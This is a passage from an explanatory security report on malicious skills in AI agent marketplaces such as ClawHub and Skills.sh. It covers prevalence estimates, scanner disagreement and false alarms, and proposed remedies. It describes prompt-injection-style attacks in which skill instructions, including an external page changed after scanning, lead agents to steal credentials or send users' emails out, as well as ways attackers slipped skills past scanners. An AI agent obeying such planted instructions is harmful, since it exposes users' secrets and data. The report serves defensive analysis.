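| January study, cited by Liu and colleagues | Two marketplaces | January | 31,132 | Skills with a vulnerability pattern | 26.1% |
| VirusTotal | None (submitted files) | October | 35,878 | Malicious skills | 6,637 (18.5%) |

Koi's first rate is about 75 times that of Liu and colleagues, mostly because of ClawHavoc. Without that campaign, Koi would have found 6 malicious skills among 2,522, or 0.24%. Liu and colleagues' rate would also fall, to 0.07%, without the one prolific publisher in their data. An attacker who can generate hundreds of near-identical skills can change a registry's rate within days, so one week's rate does not reliably predict the next week's.

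Koi's and Snyk's counts differ even though the companies examined the same registry within days of each other. Snyk counted only the cases its team had confirmed by hand and said the true number was higher. Some of the 534 skills with a critical issue were probably malicious but unconfirmed. Koi grouped skills by shared tactics, which makes every copy easy to count after the pattern is known. Unit 42 cites an even higher figure from the security company Bitdefender, which found malicious payloads in about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analyzed in the first weeks after the platform's release.

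VirusTotal's 18.5% applies to the files people submit to it, not to any registry. People often submit a file because they already suspect it, so the sample probably contains a far higher share of malware than a marketplace does.

The largest survey comes from the antivirus company ESET. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026) reports that ESET analyzed about 900,000 skills and flagged more than 3,000 (roughly one in 300) as directly malicious and another 25,000 as suspicious. Intent can be hard to judge even after close study. ESET's *security in ai agent platforms* describes a group of "debugging helper" skills that looked like a lab test because they tried to open remote-control connections within the local network, but they also led to the theft of SSH keys.

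The evidence suggests that well below 1% of the skills in the big GitHub indexes are malicious. On ClawHub, the rate in early February was somewhere between 2% and 12%. Both estimates may be out of date, since Liu and colleagues found 12.6 times as many skills when they repeated their January crawl later in 2026.

Most of these counts come from companies that sell protection. Koi announced a free tool for checking skills in the same post as its audit, Snyk's researchers recommend Snyk's scanner, and Zenity launched a scanning service on the day it presented its findings. Palo Alto Networks now sells Koi's product. These companies benefit when the threat looks large, and they decide what counts as malicious. But the evidence for ClawHavoc goes beyond Koi's own claims. Koi published the names of all 341 skills, and Unit 42 notes that the security company Trend Micro separately confirmed that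 ClawHub skills were spreading Atomic macOS Stealer.

### Why downloads are not victims

The fake Paperclip skills had more than 1.7 million installs on Skills.sh by 2 August. Zenity Labs stresses that this is not a count of people. The counter does not track unique users, and the total adds up installs of several skills from one repository, so a person who installed the whole set would be counted several times. Zenity does not know how many victims there were.

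Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that attackers can also inflate download numbers to make a skill look popular. In February they found no critical issues in the 100 most-used skills on Skills.sh, which suggested that popular skills were safer. Six months later, Zenity reported a malicious skill with more than 250,000 installs that had reached the top 150 of a leading registry and gone undetected for months.

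Even a real installation does not always lead to theft. A ClawHavoc skill did nothing until someone installed the fake prerequisite, and the Paperclip skills were harmless until an agent opened the setup guide and followed it. But the counters exclude anyone who got a skill from a copy elsewhere. Zenity warns that the Paperclip instructions may remain in other repositories and on users' machines even after the original listings are deleted.

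## How do marketplaces check submissions, and how well do the checks work?

The large skill marketplaces rely mostly on *scanners*, programs that inspect a skill and label it safe, suspicious or malicious. Scanners flag many harmless skills, often label the same skill differently, and miss real attacks.

### What ClawHub checks

Attackers began uploading known malware to ClawHub as soon as it launched. OpenClaw's developers acknowledged that they could not review so many submissions in time, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware*.

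In February 2026, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal would scan every skill. VirusTotal first looks for an earlier analysis of an identical package. If there is none, it uses a language model to analyze the package, starting with SKILL.md, describe what the code does, and flag any instructions that could push the agent into unsafe behavior. ClawHub automatically approved skills rated benign, put a warning on suspicious ones but left them available, and blocked downloads of malicious ones. OpenClaw also said it would rescan every active skill daily.

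The VirusTotal scan originally ran after a skill was published. By June, OpenClaw was running its checks before publication and applying them to each new version. An OpenAI Codex agent received the results of three scanners: VirusTotal, a search for dangerous code patterns, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which looks for hidden instructions and for behavior that doesn't match the skill's stated purpose. In a step OpenClaw calls ClawScan, the agent weighed these results along with the skill's origin and moderation history, then gave a verdict. According to an audit page on ClawHub (2026), ClawScan does not run the skill, so it can't observe what the skill does in practice.

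OpenClaw's current rules, *Security Audits*, use four main labels: Pass, Review, Warn and Malicious. A separate risk level shows how much power the skill would have if it worked as intended. An honest tool that posts to a user's accounts might get "Review" and a medium risk level. The audit now combines SkillSpector, Tencent's A.I.G scanner and ClawScan's own analysis. OpenClaw doesn't include VirusTotal in that list or say there whether it still uses the service. ClawHub also rejects any skill containing compiled Python files, because A.I.G can't yet inspect them.

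Anyone with a GitHub account can publish on ClawHub. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, signed-in users can report a listing, and moderators can hide it or ban its publisher. Moderators can lift a hold after a false alarm. If an honest author's skill has a security flaw, OpenClaw asks users to report it to the author, because ClawHub does not maintain or patch other people's code. Its moderation therefore protects against malicious skills much more than vulnerable ones.

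### Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory

Skills.sh adds a skill automatically when someone installs it from GitHub with the site's command-line tool, unless that person has turned off usage reporting. The skill's author does not need to submit it or have an account. Three security companies, Gen, Socket and Snyk, scan the listed skills. Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh* explains that the site hides skills flagged as malicious from its search results and leaderboard. Anyone who opens such a listing through a direct link sees a warning before installing. Each audit is dated and does not cover later changes, such as the one that added malware to the fake Paperclip skills.

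According to Holzbauer and colleagues, SkillsDirectory requires a GitHub login and reports using more than 50 detection rules. They also found that the website offers its own downloads, but the command-line tool downloads skills from GitHub. Someone using the tool could therefore receive files that have changed since the scan.

### How often scanners disagree

Holzbauer and colleagues compared the scanners' results on ClawHub and Skills.sh in early 2026. They also checked skills from both marketplaces with Cisco's free scanner and their own analysis based on OpenAI's GPT-5.3. The share of skills that failed ranged from 3.79% to 41.93%.

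| Scanner | Fail rate on ClawHub | Fail rate on Skills.sh |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's own scanner | 41.93% | Not used |
| VirusTotal | 36.20% | Not used |
| Gen | Not used | 13.76% |
| Snyk | Not used | 7.69% |
| Socket | Not used | 3.79% |
| Cisco | 16.74% | 14.04% |
| GPT-5.3 analysis | 38.8% | 27.28% |

Cisco's rates for the two marketplaces are close, which suggests that ClawHub looked so much worse partly because its own scanners were stricter.

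The five scanners in the Skills.sh column all checked the same 27,111 skills. Of these, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner, 6,032 by exactly one, and only 33 by all five.

Scanners sometimes produce the same findings but different verdicts. Socket publishes a skill that runs Socket's security scans. On 25 March 2026, Gen passed it on skills.sh's *socket-scan* page (2026), while Snyk's report on skills.sh failed it as high risk. Both found that the skill contained an access key and downloaded software while running. Gen recognized the key as a public one for demonstrations, but Snyk treated it as careless handling of a secret.

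*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera et al., 2026) also found little agreement among the three scanners ClawHub was using in May. All three flagged only 468 of 67,453 skills (0.69%). VirusTotal flagged 7.75%, far below the 36.20% that Holzbauer and colleagues had recorded. Koc and colleagues counted skills without a completed scan as not flagged, but counting the earlier data the same way would still give about 26%.

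Koc and colleagues, who work for OpenClaw and NVIDIA, argue that the scanners flag different skills because they check for different dangers. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawHub judged malicious, while SkillSpector flagged only 14. SkillSpector flagged three quarters of the 25,504 skills that ClawHub judged suspicious. These results fit their explanation, but ClawHub's verdicts are not independent evidence of which scanner was right, because they came from a language model that was given the scanners' results.

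The ClawHub verdicts also mark 38% of the registry as "suspicious". A warning on more than a third of listings does little to help users choose between them. Koc and colleagues cite earlier research in which software engineers routinely ignored or turned off security warnings.

### False alarms

Malicious skills are rare, so even a fairly accurate scanner raises mostly false alarms. For example, if 50 of a marketplace's 10,000 skills are malicious, a scanner that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest will raise 45 correct alarms and 995 false ones. Only about 4% of its alarms are right. Catching the other five malicious skills would hardly change that share. If the scanner wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless skills, it would raise about 10 false alarms, and most of its alarms would be right.

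To find out how many alarms were false, Holzbauer and colleagues looked at flagged skills alongside the software projects they came from. A skill that runs commands on remote computers may look alarming by itself but normal in a project for managing servers. They drew a random sample of 3,000 GitHub skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own GPT-5.3 analysis had flagged, and downloaded the repositories for 2,887 of them. A language model then compared each skill with parts of its project's documentation and code. Only 15 of the 2,887 skills (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

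The 0.52% is a share of flagged cases, not the share of all skills that are malicious. It also leaves out ClawHub, whose skills had no GitHub project to compare them with.

Two researchers checked the method by reviewing 18 repositories by hand and judged all of them harmless. A random sample that small would contain no malicious repositories about one time in 20, even if 15% of the flagged repositories were malicious.

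Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could also build a convincing project around a malicious skill. The fake Paperclip skills came with a copy of Paperclip's real source code, so they would probably have seemed to match it. The study is strong evidence that most alarms about GitHub skills are false, but much weaker evidence about how many malicious skills remain among them.

### Attacks that scanners missed

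*MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner that traces how data moves between a skill's files. One example is a troubleshooting skill that steals cloud credentials. SKILL.md tells the agent to collect diagnostic information, a settings file adds the user's credentials to the collection, and a script uploads everything to an outside server. Each file looks plausible on its own, and the theft is visible only when they are read together.

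The MalSkills scanner flagged 620 of the 150,108 skills that researchers had collected from seven registries. The researchers reviewed all 620 by hand and confirmed 400 as malicious. Of those 400, 262 were previously undisclosed and came from three registries that already had security checks: ClawHub (230), SkillsDirectory (25) and Skills.sh (7).

The marketplaces had not yet confirmed these findings when Wang and colleagues published them. The ClawHub sample came partly from an archive of the registry, so some of the 230 may no longer have been available to install. But the researchers reviewed only the skills that MalSkills flagged, so it could have missed others.

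Wang and colleagues also tested the detection program that Liu and colleagues had used to find their 157 malicious skills. It caught only 9 of 100 known malicious skills from ClawHub. They note that Liu and colleagues designed it for a large survey, not as a complete detector. The result is still a reason to think the true rate of malicious skills in that survey was well above 0.16%.

The most detailed test of individual scanners comes from Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*. They used 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 popular ones from ClawHub that they assumed were harmless. These are the results for some of the best-known scanners:

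| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with a language model | 98.4% | 937 (23.4%) |
| Cisco, with a language model | 92.7% | 1,465 (36.6%) |
| Tencent's A.I.G | 86.6% | 620 (15.5%) |
| Snyk | 28.7% | 82 (2.1%) |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 4 (0.1%) |

Scanners that use a language model to read the whole skill catch more attacks, but they also flag many legitimate skills that install software or request keys. The A.I.G scanner caught 99.2% of attacks in code but only 74.8% of those in written instructions.

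VirusTotal's low score comes from a test set that included 3,214 malicious skills Guo and colleagues generated themselves, to cover types of attack that are rare in practice. On the 703 that real attackers had published, VirusTotal caught 87.9%. Most of those skills delivered ordinary malware, which VirusTotal is good at recognizing. It caught only 9.1% of the 33 whose main purpose was to steal credentials. Its count of four false positives may also be too low, because the harmless skills had already passed ClawHub's screening, which included VirusTotal.

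Neither benchmark tested ClawScan, the system that combines the results of several scanners to make ClawHub's final decision. ClawScan might do better than any of those scanners alone.

### A skill that changed after the scan

In June 2026, the security company AIR reported a test in which it published a harmless skill that relied on instructions from an outside web page. Every scanner AIR tried marked the skill safe, including Cisco's, NVIDIA's and those on Skills.sh. AIR later changed the page, and agents that followed the new instructions sent their users' email addresses to AIR.

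AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents. The Hacker News (2026) notes that nobody has independently confirmed the figure and that AIR was launching its own managed skill marketplace. There is stronger evidence that unsafe skills can pass review. Anthropic's documentation had already warned that a skill can become unsafe if it fetches outside content that changes after review. Three weeks before AIR's report, the security firm Trail of Bits got malicious test skills past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on Skills.sh. It concluded that an attacker can keep adjusting a skill until it passes.

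OpenClaw acknowledged some of these limits when it introduced VirusTotal scanning. It warned that harmful instructions in ordinary language would not match a virus signature, and that a clean scan does not mean a skill is safe. Its current documentation has a similar warning about the "Pass" label. These warnings are fair, but they leave the decision to users, many of whom can't judge a skill's code or instructions.

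### Proposed remedies

If marketplaces kept a fixed copy of each skill, as Holzbauer and colleagues recommend, an attacker who took over a repository could not change what users install. The Paperclip attacker would have had to submit the altered skills as new versions, which the marketplace could scan. The agent must also check that it received the right copy, the step that failed in Plugin4Shell. A fixed copy would not have stopped AIR's test, because the skill's own files never had to change.

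Rescanning can catch malware that scanners did not recognize the first time. It is less useful when the change is on an outside page and the scanner reads only the submitted files, as ClawHub's does. Scanners could also check linked pages regularly, but they would still miss changes made between checks. Rejecting skills that take their instructions from outside pages would be more reliable, but it would also exclude legitimate skills that send agents to a product's official documentation.

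Better information about publishers would help because a few accounts publish many of the malicious skills. Two accounts published 569 of the 703 real malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected. Banning such accounts early would remove a lot of malware, but attackers can open new accounts. ClawHub now gives each skill a "Skill Card" that shows who published it and where it came from. Koc and colleagues also describe a plan for digital signatures, which ClawHub had not yet introduced. A signature can show that a skill came from a particular publisher, but not that the publisher is honest or still controls the account.

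Narrower permissions and sandboxing limit the damage even when nobody recognizes the attack. The security company Adversa AI points out that skills have no identity of their own, so an administrator can't give a skill fewer rights than the agent has. With separate permissions, a skill for formatting documents could work without access to passwords or the internet. This would help less with a skill that needs sensitive access, such as one that manages email.

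NVIDIA's OpenShell runs OpenClaw in a sandbox with rules about network access and other actions. The security company Penligent says OpenShell enforces these rules outside the agent's own process. The agent therefore can't turn them off when a malicious skill tells it to. But the rules have to allow whatever the user's work requires, and an attacker can misuse that access. A sandbox around the agent would also not have protected ClawHavoc victims who installed the fake prerequisite themselves, because that program ran outside the agent.
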